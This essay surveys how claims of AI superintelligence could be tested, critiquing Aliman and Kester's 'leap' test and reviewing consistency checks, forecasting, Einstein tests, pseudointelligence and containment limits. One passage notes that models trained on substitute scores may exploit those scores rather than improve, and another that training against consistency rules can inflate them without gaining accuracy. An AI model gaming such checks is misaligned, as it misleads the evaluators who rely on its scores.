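Aliman thinks algorithms can repeat known theories quickly and reliably. They can also mine dark matter and generate dark energy faster than people can, though less reliably. She thinks only people can tunnel, and that they do so reliably, but nobody can predict how long it will take.

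### Three criteria and an order of events

Aliman and Kester hold that a rigorous test must meet at least three criteria:

1. The baseline is the whole of present-day civilization, and anyone who is willing may be a judge.
2. The developers give a new and better explanation of how they built the system and why intelligence, creativity and consciousness are algorithmic.
3. The system makes several leaps in a row, each at the level of a civilization.

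The developers must first disclose all of their software and hardware, and Aliman does not accept security as a reason for secrecy. The judges then check whether the system can reliably make leaps at all, as she thinks every civilization can. Finally, the system has to make several leaps sooner than humanity would. Nobody may automate the judging, because she thinks only conscious beings can recognize a better explanation. For developers who make an even grander claim, she adds the harder task of predicting where and when people will make their own leaps.

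Aliman and Kester derive their definition of superintelligence from the test. A superintelligence is an algorithm that can make any number of such leaps with "arbitrary higher reliability and arbitrary lower latency" than all of civilization, where latency is the time a leap takes.

This definition is much stricter than Bostrom's. A system that was far better than people at medicine, law, engineering and running companies, but never produced a revolutionary theory, would probably meet his standard of "virtually all domains" but not theirs. In a footnote to a later commentary, *The Deepfake Universe Apocalypse?*, Aliman and Kester reply to readers who find the definition too strict. A weaker system would leave some tasks for people, they argue, so nobody should say that it surpasses the whole of civilization or makes humanity obsolete. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that humanity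 is obsolete, but Bostrom's definition doesn't include that claim, and a system could transform the world while leaving people something to do.

### Reliability and speed

A test that requires reliability needs a deadline. Suppose a civilization has a 1% chance of making a leap each year. Its chance of making at least one is 63% over 100 years and 99% over 459 years. With unlimited time, that chance gets as close to 100% as anyone likes, which may be what Aliman means when she says that people make leaps at unpredictable times but with arbitrarily high reliability. An algorithm with the same 1% chance would be equally reliable. If the test has a deadline, however, humanity might fail it.

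Speed is easier to measure, but the result depends on the unit. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's account of how it solved the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 copies of an internal model, working in parallel, reached a proposed solution in 88 hours and spent another 17 hours writing and checking it in Lean. In elapsed time, they were far faster than mathematicians, who had worked on these equations since the nineteenth century. In total hours worked, the 88 hours come to about 880,000, roughly what 440 people work in a year. Aliman and Kester's criterion uses elapsed time. This seems right when the baseline is humanity, which can also put many people on a problem at once, but it means that a developer can improve its result by renting more computers.

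No finite test can show "arbitrary" speed, because five leaps in a week show only a rate of five a week. Aliman defends the demand by arguing that if creativity were algorithmic, only physics would limit it. A machine might then make a leap in every Planck time, the shortest interval meaningful in current physics, so a few leaps at more than human speed would be a modest demand. But sorting a list is algorithmic, and it still takes more time and energy as the list gets longer. Theories also need observations. Astronomers had to wait for an eclipse in 1919 to check how far the Sun bends starlight, and they would have had to wait even if Einstein had worked faster.

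### From solar power to a new universe

Aliman and Kester take their tasks from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, whose researchers have long speculated about what more advanced civilizations could do. The best-known ranking is by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who proposed in 1964 to classify civilizations by the power they use. A Type I civilization commands power on the scale of a planet, Type II on the scale of a star and Type III on the scale of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

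K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so its K is 0.73. Type I begins at 10¹⁶ watts, or 500 times as much.

The astronomer Avi Loeb ranks civilizations by how well they can control their own living conditions. Aliman uses his classes in her illustration of the test:

| Class | What the civilization can do |
|---|---|
| D | it damages its planet's ability to support life |
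| C | it can maintain its living conditions on its planet without its star's energy |
| B | it can live independently of its planet and its star |
| A | it can recreate the conditions that produced it, by making a new universe in a laboratory |

Loeb puts present-day humanity nearest to class D.

The last task has some basis in physics. In 1990, the physicists Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven asked whether a small bubble of the right kind of space could become a universe through quantum tunnelling, and other physicists have taken the idea seriously since. Aliman and Kester mention using a Planck collider, a particle accelerator about a million billion times as powerful as the largest one on Earth. In the usual calculations, the new universe separates from ours and looks from outside like a tiny black hole, so judges could not look inside to see whether the experiment had worked.

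A more basic weakness of the Kardashev scale as a test of intelligence is that it measures energy use. If humanity's power use grew by 2% a year, it would reach Type I in about 314 years, and people might get there by building enough solar panels, using known physics. A superintelligence might design a planetary power system in an afternoon, but people could take decades to build it. Aliman and Kester partly avoid this problem in the universe task by asking for an explanation that people could act on immediately, not for the universe itself. The same change would improve the other tasks, though a plan that depends on new physics would still need an experiment before anybody should believe it.

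### Why one test for every kind of machine

Aliman wants a single test that works for deep learning, neuro-symbolic systems, quantum algorithms, and any mixture of them. Deep learning trains large neural networks on data. Neuro-symbolic systems combine such networks with explicit rules and logic, and quantum algorithms run on computers that exploit quantum physics.

One of her reasons is that the approaches already affect one another. Errors from deep-learning systems get into the public record, and a neuro-symbolic or quantum system that learns from that record may inherit them. The better reason is that each developer makes the same claim. If two companies both say that their machine surpasses humanity, it would be strange to let one prove it by playing chess and the other by factoring numbers. "Quantum supremacy", for instance, means that a quantum computer has done a calculation that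 would take ordinary computers impractically long. The calculation may be useless, and doing it is not evidence of intelligence.

A single test is also fair to quantum computers. An ordinary computer can in principle simulate any quantum algorithm, though often too slowly to be practical. The two can therefore solve the same problems and differ only in speed and resource use. The last stage of Aliman's procedure would measure these differences.

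Her second criterion fits badly with this neutrality. If leaps are what count, judges should not need a theory of why the machine can make them, just as they don't need one for people.

### Can builders make something that understands more than they do?

The belief that no algorithm can pass depends on a premise that Aliman calls the "impossibility of reliable stupidity-based construction". According to this premise, builders cannot reliably create something that understands more theories about the workings of the universe as a whole than they do. It would follow that people can't build an algorithm that surpasses them, and that a narrow program can't improve itself into a general intelligence.

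The mathematician I. J. Good assumed the opposite in 1965. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane recount that he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes people in all intellectual activities, and called the first such machine the last invention that humans would need to make. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. If Aliman's premise is true, neither the first of these steps nor any later one is possible.

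Aliman presents the premise as a postulate, so the natural way to test it is to look for counterexamples. One apparent counterexample is that pupils often come to understand more than their teachers. Aliman can reply that no teacher can guarantee this, and that her premise says "reliably". But a rare success becomes reliable when there are enough pupils. If one pupil in 1,000 goes on to a discovery that the teachers could not have made, a school system with 10,000 pupils has a better than 99.99% chance of producing at least one. Aliman could also reply that teachers don't build their pupils, who are conscious and make their own leaps. That may be right, but then her view of consciousness already separates pupils from machines without the premise.

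Evolution is a harder case, because natural selection understands no theories and yet it produced Einstein. Aliman allows x to be zero, so she evidently means the premise to cover builders with no understanding. She could reply that evolution isn't an entity, or that it took billions of years and might easily have produced only bacteria. Those differences are real, but they suggest that building without understanding is slow and uncertain rather than impossible. A developer can also speed up the process by trying millions of variations and keeping the ones that work.

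Builders don't need to know what their product will reveal, although the premise seems plausible because they usually have to understand how the product works. A watchmaker who doesn't understand escapements will make bad watches, but Galileo built a telescope without knowing that Jupiter had moons. DeepMind's programmers could not have played AlphaZero's best moves, but they knew how to make a program that would search for them and how to tell when it had won. People can work on the search for scientific theories too, though it is far harder than searching for a chess move, mainly because no rule determines when a theory has succeeded.

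The AI results of 2026 bear on the premise in the same way. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes six months in which OpenAI's models resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points separated by equal distances and then the Navier–Stokes problem, before Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The engineers who built these models did not know the proofs. These results don't strictly refute Aliman, because the premise concerns only theories about the universe as a whole, and a theorem about prime numbers isn't one. But they remove much of the premise's intuitive appeal. If people can build machines that discover facts about numbers that no person knew, Aliman needs to explain why they can't do the same in physics.

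Aliman and Kester also argue that anyone who expects machines to automate all of science must assume that both people and the universe are algorithms. They include the universe because science includes cosmology, and they think automating cosmology would mean predicting how the universe develops. They cite physicists who think the universe can't be compressed into a program. The physicists may be right, but cosmologists do their work without predicting everything the universe will do, and a machine that did the same work better wouldn't have to either.

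Aliman and Kester also think that if people were algorithms, rational thought would be impossible and science would be meaningless. But Lean's kernel is an algorithm, and it is better than any mathematician at telling a valid step from an invalid one. Being an algorithm evidently doesn't prevent something from getting the right answer for good reasons.

### Is the Riemann proof a leap?

If any theorem is a leap, the Riemann hypothesis is a good candidate. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls it the "most classical and compelling" of the seven problems for which the institute offered $1 million each. The mathematician Kit Yates believes people will look back on the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Yates compares the proof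 to Move 37, a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that astonished expert Go players in 2016.

By Aliman's definitions, the proof looks like mining. Mathematicians already knew the question, so it was part of their epistemic matter, and the proof follows from axioms they already accepted. Move 37 would be mining too, since it was legal under rules people had known for centuries. But every proof follows from axioms. If that makes a proof mining, then Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also mining, and no mathematician has ever made a leap by proving something.

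Aliman might therefore accept a proof as a leap if it introduced a new way of doing mathematics. Terence Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields. It is not yet clear whether Claude and Alpöge's proof contains either, which Williams attributes to its length, breadth and rough state. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge has admitted he was joking when he said the prose version was 250,000 pages long, and that it is really 60,000. He thinks most of it is unnecessary, so a shorter version may eventually show what the ideas were.

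Even if mathematicians find something new in the proof, Aliman could still decline to credit the machine. She holds that only people can make leaps, and that when a person works with an algorithm, the person supplies the new core while the algorithm may help write it up. On that view the theta lifts, if they were a leap, were Alpöge's, although he says they were Claude's idea. So whatever the mathematicians find, her theory lets her say either that the proof was mining or that a human made the leap.

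Blind judging would prevent this. The organizers could give judges 20 mathematical results by people and machines, with names and working methods removed. The judges would mark each one as mining or a leap before learning who had produced it. Aliman already wants people to judge explanations by their content, so she would have little reason to object. The organizers would need results that the judges didn't already know. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes one they might have used, a rival manuscript that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Readers reported problems in it within hours of its release, but a corrected version would give judges a human attempt at the same theorem to compare with Claude's.

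### What would refute the theory

In response to the charge that nothing could prove them wrong, Aliman and Kester say that their theory rules out something specific. They would regard it as provisionally refuted if an algorithm made several leaps at the level of a civilization and somebody also produced a better theory of why intelligence is algorithmic. Many theories about the mind are less specific about what would refute them.

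The answer is correct, but it protects the theory from all but the most extraordinary evidence. Someone who says that machines can't fly, and accepts only a trip to another star as a counterexample, is also making a refutable claim, but one that aeroplanes wouldn't refute. Aliman relies on the philosophy of Karl Popper, who admired theories that ran a risk of being refuted, and a theory runs little risk if only an event centuries away could count against it.

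The standard may also change. Aliman writes that people can agree to change the criteria for a new and better explanation, and that they now have to judge novelty against the dark matter that algorithms can mine and the dark energy they can generate. She probably means that people shouldn't be impressed by what machines can churn out. But if every new machine achievement raises the standard for novelty, machines can never meet it.

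She and Kester criticize others for something similar. Aliman accuses AI companies of "ad-hoc maneuvers" when they revise their definitions of AGI. Aliman and Kester complain that people who fear superintelligence won't accept any number of failures to build it as a sign that it is impossible, and they compare this to doomsday cults. The complaint has some force, since those people can always say "not yet". But it applies equally to anyone who won't accept any number of successes as a sign that superintelligence is possible.

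They could fix this by naming the least impressive thing their theory forbids. For example, they might predict that before 2035 no algorithm will propose a physical theory that conflicts with a current one, predicts something nobody expected, and survives three independent experiments. If an algorithm did this, it would count against their theory. If none did despite serious attempts, their theory would deserve more credence than it has now.

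### The comparison with perpetual motion

Aliman and Kester call an algorithmic superintelligence an "epistemic perpetuum mobile", a machine that would produce new knowledge forever, as a perpetual-motion machine would produce energy. The comparison works well when they use it to object to companies defining AGI as they please. They point out that nobody would let a social-media poll decide what counts as perpetual motion.

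The comparison with perpetual-motion machines fails as an argument for impossibility. Physicists reject those machines because energy is conserved. Many experiments have measured energy in joules before and after and found the same total. Nobody has found a conservation law for explanations. When a teacher explains gravity to 30 pupils, the teacher still understands it afterwards, and up to 30 more people do too.

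The nearest thing to such a law is a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A program that receives no outside data can't print anything whose complexity is much greater than its own length. Within this limit, it can still produce things that are new to people. For example, a short program can list every theorem that follows from a set of axioms, including those nobody has thought of, even though the information was already in the axioms.

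An AI system can also use outside data. A heat pump can deliver three units of heat for every unit of electricity, which would look like perpetual motion to someone who overlooked the heat it takes from the outside air. Similarly, an AI that can request experiments gets information its builders never had.

Aliman and Kester's other comparison, with alchemy, undermines their argument. They note that physicists have made gold from bismuth, but say that doing so reliably would be prohibitively expensive "and is thus impossible". Something that people have done at great expense is possible, and the price of computing has long been falling.

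### The test without the belief

Aliman and Kester suggest that people who disagree about whether minds are algorithms could use the test together. To do so, they would have to drop the demand for a theory of consciousness but still require developers to disclose how they built the system, which helps judges find hidden human help. They could also ask for an explanation of the result instead of the machine. The Clay Mathematics Institute does roughly this. It calls the Riemann proof historic but won't pay the $1 million until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Its rules also require a wait of at least two years after publication, MoveTheNeedle.news reports.

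The requirement of several leaps is worth keeping. Suppose humanity makes one leap of the required size per decade on average, at random times. It has about a 10% chance of making at least one in a given year, so a machine that made one leap in a year might be no faster than people. The chance of three or more in a year is about one in 6,500, so three would be strong evidence of superhuman speed, provided the judges had agreed beforehand on what counts as a leap.

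The tasks could also be more practical. Aliman mentions nuclear fusion, quantum computing and much better batteries as things that humanity wants and still struggles with. A system might have to produce working designs for all three within two years, and outsiders would build and test them. The designs might need only mining, but a machine that produced all three so quickly would have outdone humanity on problems that humanity badly wants solved.

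Measuring what humanity can do on its own is harder, because scientists now use AI every day. If a physicist makes a breakthrough with Claude's help, it's unclear whether the breakthrough belongs in the human total. Organizers could compare the machine with humanity's record before about 2020, but there were fewer scientists then, and their instruments were worse.

Even in this form, the test meets some of the five requirements better than others. It can measure further above the best humans than any other framework, since no human team has come near the top of Loeb's scale. A new theory that outsiders confirm by experiment is also very hard to fake. The baseline is explicit, but the tasks are only partly so, because Aliman and Kester give no rule that would let two judges agree on what counts as a leap. Outsiders also need new problems each time they repeat the test, because a machine that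 produces an already public theory may have copied it.

As published, the test also does badly on the requirement that it can come out either way, because its designers are sure of the answer and can explain away most surprises. A system could pass if the impossibility thesis were dropped, but a failure would still mean little. Humanity can't make a universe either, so failing doesn't distinguish an ordinary chatbot from a machine that outdoes people at almost everything.

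The November claim fails in either version. Musk named no system, and Anthropic has neither disclosed everything about how it built Claude nor offered a new theory of intelligence. Even if judges waived both demands and gave Claude full credit for the proof, Claude would have made one leap in one field when the test requires several, and proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't move humanity up either Kardashev's scale or Loeb's. This verdict doesn't depend on whether the theta lifts were a new kind of mathematics. Somebody who uses Bostrom's definition would give the verdict little weight and would see Fable 5.2's failures at ordinary freelance work as much better evidence against the claim.

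## Judging answers that no judge could have produced

Aliman and Kester need judges who can recognize a better theory than any person has thought of. Ordinary exams have the same problem once a system is better than its examiners. Suppose an examiner writes 1,000 physics questions with numerical answers and gets 90% of the answers right. A system that gets 98% right, with errors unrelated to the examiner's, will agree with the answer key on about 882 questions and disagree on 118. The examiner will mark all 118 as mistakes, although the system will be right on about 98 of them. The system will therefore score about 88%, slightly below the examiner's own accuracy of 90%.

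Essays and plans are harder still to judge because they have no answer key. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* that experts can't reliably find a stronger model's flaws or tell which of two answers is better. Testers can get round this in several ways, each of which works for only some kinds of question.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

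A sceptic who sends a company the product of two secret primes can check an answer that the sceptic could never have found by factoring the number. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, because the smaller factor, 83, is the 23rd prime, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. With two 500-digit primes, the same search would take more than 10⁴⁹⁵ divisions, while a laptop can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second. The best known methods for ordinary computers need far fewer steps than this search, but they still take vastly longer than the check.

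People can also check a formal proof they could not have produced, so even those who did not understand the Riemann proof could confirm it. Likewise, a laboratory can check a route from the chemistry contest by following it, even if its staff would not have thought of it.

Stronger claims about an answer can be harder to check. If a system plans a delivery route through 200 towns, anyone can add up the distances and confirm that the route is 3,000 kilometres long. Confirming that no shorter route exists is much harder. Bostrom's definition only requires a system to do better than people, so an examiner can compare the route with the best one that human planners found.

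Many important questions have no such check. Nobody can multiply out a foreign policy to see whether it was the right one.

### Catching errors without knowing the answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing a system by looking for contradictions among its answers. For example, a system that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should also have given it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure was lower, at least one of the forecasts was wrong, and an examiner could see this without knowing anything about football.

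Researchers checked for contradictions in the ratings of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same. Among 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.05 in about 20%, and by more than 0.5 in about 180 positions. A program that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many. Leela would still beat every human, so a contradiction proves that a system has made an error, but not that it is worse than people. People also contradict themselves, for example by rating a detailed story as more likely than one part of it.

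Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models by asking for probabilities about the next day's share prices. They put each question in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. In one case, a model gave these figures, where "small" means within one standard deviation of zero:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Small fall | 40.00% |
| Small rise | 38.33% |
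| Small fall or small rise | 81.67% |

The last figure should be the sum of the other two, 78.33%. To measure the error, treat each probability as the cost of a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. A gambler who buys the first two tickets for $78.33 and sells the third for $81.67 keeps the $3.34 difference whatever happens. If the price changes only slightly, the gambler collects $100 on one ticket and pays out $100 on another, and if it changes a lot, no ticket pays.

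A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when the probabilities are consistent with one another. An examiner can therefore score a model's consistency without waiting to see what happens to the shares. Andrews and Sarkar also found that adding irrelevant details to a question could make the answers ten times as inconsistent.

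Passing such a check proves much less than failing it, because even a forecaster who was certain that every share would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow would be perfectly consistent. Still, the more consistent of the 15 models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar link in older models, although some of its ten rules predicted accuracy well and others hardly at all.

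That link could weaken if developers trained models to pass the tests. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews evidence that training can make models more consistent. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that removed its own contradictions under certain rules. It became more consistent on those rules but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. Examiners should therefore keep some of their rules secret.

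Simple consistency checks may also find fewer and fewer contradictions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models and found two that were consistent to within about two percentage points on average. Even when a check finds a contradiction, it doesn't show which answer is wrong. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a model gives one election result a 40% chance and a second result, which can't happen without the first, a 50% chance. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction but makes the first forecast worse if 40% was correct.

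### Waiting for the outcome

Events can settle a forecast without any expert. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − x)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A tester can have a system and the best human forecasters answer the same questions on the same day. Human ability doesn't limit how well the system can score, but chance does, since the best forecast anyone can give for a fair coin toss is 50%.

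Because of chance, a tester also needs many questions. Suppose the system picks the right outcome 75% of the time and the best human team 70%, and their errors are unrelated. The tester would need about 640 questions for the five-point gap to be twice as large as its typical random error. Long-term questions also take years to resolve. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts for 2028, so researchers can look for contradictions now and measure accuracy later. Fluri and colleagues point out that a forecast can also change what happens. For example, if people trust a system that predicts a bank run, they may cause one.

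Experiments have fewer of these problems, because scientists can often choose when to run them and can repeat them. If a system predicts the lifetime of a new battery before anyone has built one, outsiders can build ten and measure how long they last. This tests the prediction even if nobody understands the system's reasoning.

Testers can also check a system's forecasts about itself. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Only 87 were usable, partly because other people had already resolved some. The model's forecasts were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities, so asking a model what it can do can't replace testing it.

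### Rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He would count success as AGI. In this "Einstein test", the system would have to make a discovery that is new to it, but the judges would already know a good answer, supported by a century of experiments.

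Several teams tried versions of this in 2026. 科技日报's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes two of them. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on pre-1900 text. He told it about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and about Einstein's thought experiment with a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and imitated the style of old physics texts without seeming to understand them. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on pre-1930 text, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents are often misdated and digitizing them introduces errors.

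Either result would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on, so the model might fail only because it was small. If it passes, the answer may have leaked through later text in the training data or through hints in the prompt. For example, a prompt might mention that a person in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. Noticing why this mattered was a large part of Einstein's achievement, so the hint would give away much of the answer.

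Disguising the problem for a modern model doesn't work well either. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a small open model had to identify which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence, in three historical episodes and two invented ones. It was right 87% of the time with real names and 48% with disguised ones, where guessing would give 50%. The exception was relativity, which it still got right every time because it could recognize the algebra. The Einstein test therefore needs a model trained from scratch, so nobody can give the test to the version of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis.

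In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) predicts that language models will fail. He distinguishes deduction (deriving consequences from premises), induction (finding a general rule in many examples) and abduction (inventing a hypothesis to explain something puzzling). Einstein had too little data for induction, and deduction can't supply its own axioms, so he needed abduction. Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly have done the deductions. He may be right about current models, but one historical case is weak evidence for his conclusion that they are "structurally incapable" of inventing such assumptions.

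科技日报 also describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues. They gave a model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it produced a different wrong law for each system. The model was specialized for orbits, so the result is weak evidence about general-purpose models.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, a 2026 paper on AI and discovery in physics, suggests an alternative that avoids most of these problems. Examiners could invent a world with hidden laws and ask the system to work them out. Gravity there might weaken with the cube of the distance and act only between objects of different temperatures. No text about that world exists, so the answers can't leak into training data, and any current model can take the test. As with factoring, the examiners have the easier job, because writing a law takes less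 skill than inferring it from data. Giving the same data to teams of physicists would provide a human baseline. If systems did very well in invented worlds but still found no new theory of the real one, the theories left to find might be too complicated or too hard to test.

### When the experts are wrong

Examiners can also use questions that experts have only just answered, but any mistakes in the experts' answers would then affect the grading. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. One requires the solver to adapt a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, then solve the resulting equations numerically. Each problem has an answer that a computer can check but nobody could guess.

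GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web access, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of about $2.30. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Without web access both got 46, so the models seem to have memorized much of the literature. Each agent attempted the set only once, and 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%.

The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. These corrections are fairly convincing, since two parties who independently reach the same unguessable number are probably both right. However, some of the experts had used AI tools, so their solutions were not always fully independent of AI. Examiners who recheck only the disagreements will also miss any error that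 the expert and the model share.

Flawed test questions are a common problem. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) describes a Yale-led study that regraded six widely used physics tests. Of 250 answers that the tests had counted as wrong, only 12 were real physics errors by the model. Some leading models had scored as low as 30%. After the researchers fixed the flawed questions, scores rose as high as 94%.

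It would be safer to treat a disagreement as unresolved. The examiners could send both answers to independent experts who didn't know which was the machine's and had time to redo the calculation.

### Intelligence relative to an evaluator

In *Pseudointelligence* (2023), Murty, Paradise and Sharma start from the weakness of judges and borrow an idea from cryptography. Numbers that a computer generates with a formula aren't really random, but they count as pseudorandom if a stated class of observers can't tell them from coin tosses. An observer with a faster computer might be able to. Similarly, a model is pseudointelligent relative to a class of evaluators and a set of capabilities if those evaluators can't tell the model from something that really has the capabilities.

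An evaluator e questions the model g for several rounds and then accepts or rejects it. The evaluator's power to tell the model from the real capability μ is

dist(g, μ) = |P(e accepts g) − P(e accepts μ)|

The model and the evaluator each learn from their own samples of correct answers. The method that produced the model is pseudointelligent if, for every capability on the list, this distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold however small the testers make ε and δ, though the model and the evaluator may both use more samples when these values are smaller.

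Suppose a tired referee accepts 95% of correct proofs and 93% of a model's proofs. The distance between these rates is 0.02, so at ε = 0.05 the referee can't tell the two sets of proofs apart. If the proofs were written formally, Lean's kernel might accept all of the correct ones but only 40% of the model's, a distance of 0.60. The model is the same in both cases, so saying that it "can prove theorems" is incomplete unless we also say who or what checked the proofs.

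Murty and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims a model is intelligent must name the evaluator and the capabilities, and that spending on evaluation should grow with spending on models. They also reject self-evaluation as support for such a claim when the evaluator is derived directly from the model, since it may share the model's blind spots. A pass from a weak judge shows little about a strong system, though any difference the judge can see is still real.

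But that difference may be in the model's favour. Because the formula uses the absolute value, a model far better than the reference is as easy to distinguish from it as one that is far worse. If the reference is the best human work, a superintelligence would fail for answering too well, as it would in the imitation game. The testers could use perfect answers as the reference, but the evaluator would then need samples of them, and nobody has any for questions beyond human ability. The framework is more useful as a rule for stating claims than as a test for superintelligence.

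Testers can make a weak judge stronger. Huang and colleagues describe dividing a hard answer into parts that people can check, having an AI critic point out flaws, and having AI systems debate while a person decides who won. These methods help only if the AI assistants don't make the same mistakes as the system under test.

### What a test can establish

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any harmless program P ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful, so the checker would judge it harmful only if P finishes. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it finishes, so the checker can't exist. Alfonseca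 and colleagues add that the same obstacle prevents any program from deciding, for every possible program, whether it is superintelligent, which seems to make testing such claims hopeless.

No method can determine whether every possible program will finish, but anyone can see that a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 will. A test with a deadline avoids the difficulty, because the chemistry contest ends after two weeks whether or not the system has finished. People also successfully rate chess engines by having them play, without proving anything about every position. The result does rule out a universal tester that guarantees how any system will behave on every future input. That is a serious limit for safety, but a claim of superintelligence needs only good evidence about what one system can do.

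In practice, the limits of each method matter more:

| Method | Tasks and baseline explicit | Range above the best humans | Hard to fake | Repeatable by outsiders | Can come out either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are easy to check | yes, if people compete too | yes | yes | yes, with new problems | yes, for that task |
| Consistency checks | tasks yes, baseline no | yes | partly, since developers can train for them | yes, with access to the model | only against |
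| Forecasts and experiments | yes | yes, up to the limit set by chance | yes, if registered in advance | yes, with new questions | yes |
| Einstein test | mostly | no | only if nothing leaks | only by training a new model | weakly |
| Invented worlds | yes, if people compete too | yes | yes, if the laws stay secret | yes, with new worlds | yes, for that kind of reasoning |
| Pseudointelligence | yes | no | depends on the evaluator | yes, if the evaluator is public | mainly against |

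### From checkable tasks to the rest

The strongest results so far, including the Riemann proof and TheoPhysEval, come from tasks with checkable answers. But "virtually all domains" includes many tasks that nobody can check this way. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does at the two kinds of task.

Training works best where a computer can check the answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that developers training models on creative writing use substitutes for this check, such as another model's score or the agreement among a model's own answers. A model may then learn to exploit the substitute instead of writing better.

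Chandra and colleagues see a similar gap in physics. A physicist has to choose an interesting question, turn it into a calculation, and switch to a related question if the first proves too hard. In their experience, agents are poor at changing direction and have little taste in problems. They stress that this is an impression they have not measured.

The opposing view is that ability on easily scored tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to score. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work by looking at it, have risen steeply. METR also reports that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of the much weaker GPT-2. The trained model performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so a model can outperform the one that supplied its training answers. The historian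 Benjamin Breen says in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026) that models do best when someone can clearly prove or disprove a solution. But he expects groups of historians working with current models to make numerous advances, which he says was not the case a year earlier.

Both sides could be right. If a model's success rate rises from 50% to 95% on checkable tasks and from 20% to 40% on open-ended ones, its success rate on open-ended tasks has doubled. The gap between the two has also grown, from 30 percentage points to 55. The 40% matters more than the gap for a claim of superintelligence.

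Testers could check whether a panel can recognise good answers by using questions that nobody can answer yet but somebody will be able to answer later. Suppose a system and the best human experts each advise 200 school districts on which of two reading programmes to adopt. A panel rates the advice immediately, and each district tries both programmes in different schools. Two years later, testers use the pupils' results to see whose advice was better and whether the panel's ratings predicted this. Burden calls the ability of ratings to predict later results predictive validity, and thinks evaluators should prioritise it. If the panel's ratings lacked it, testers would have little reason to trust similar panels on questions where answers can never be checked against results.

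Such a trial would be one way to find out whether the ability of the version of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis extends beyond problems whose answers can be checked quickly.

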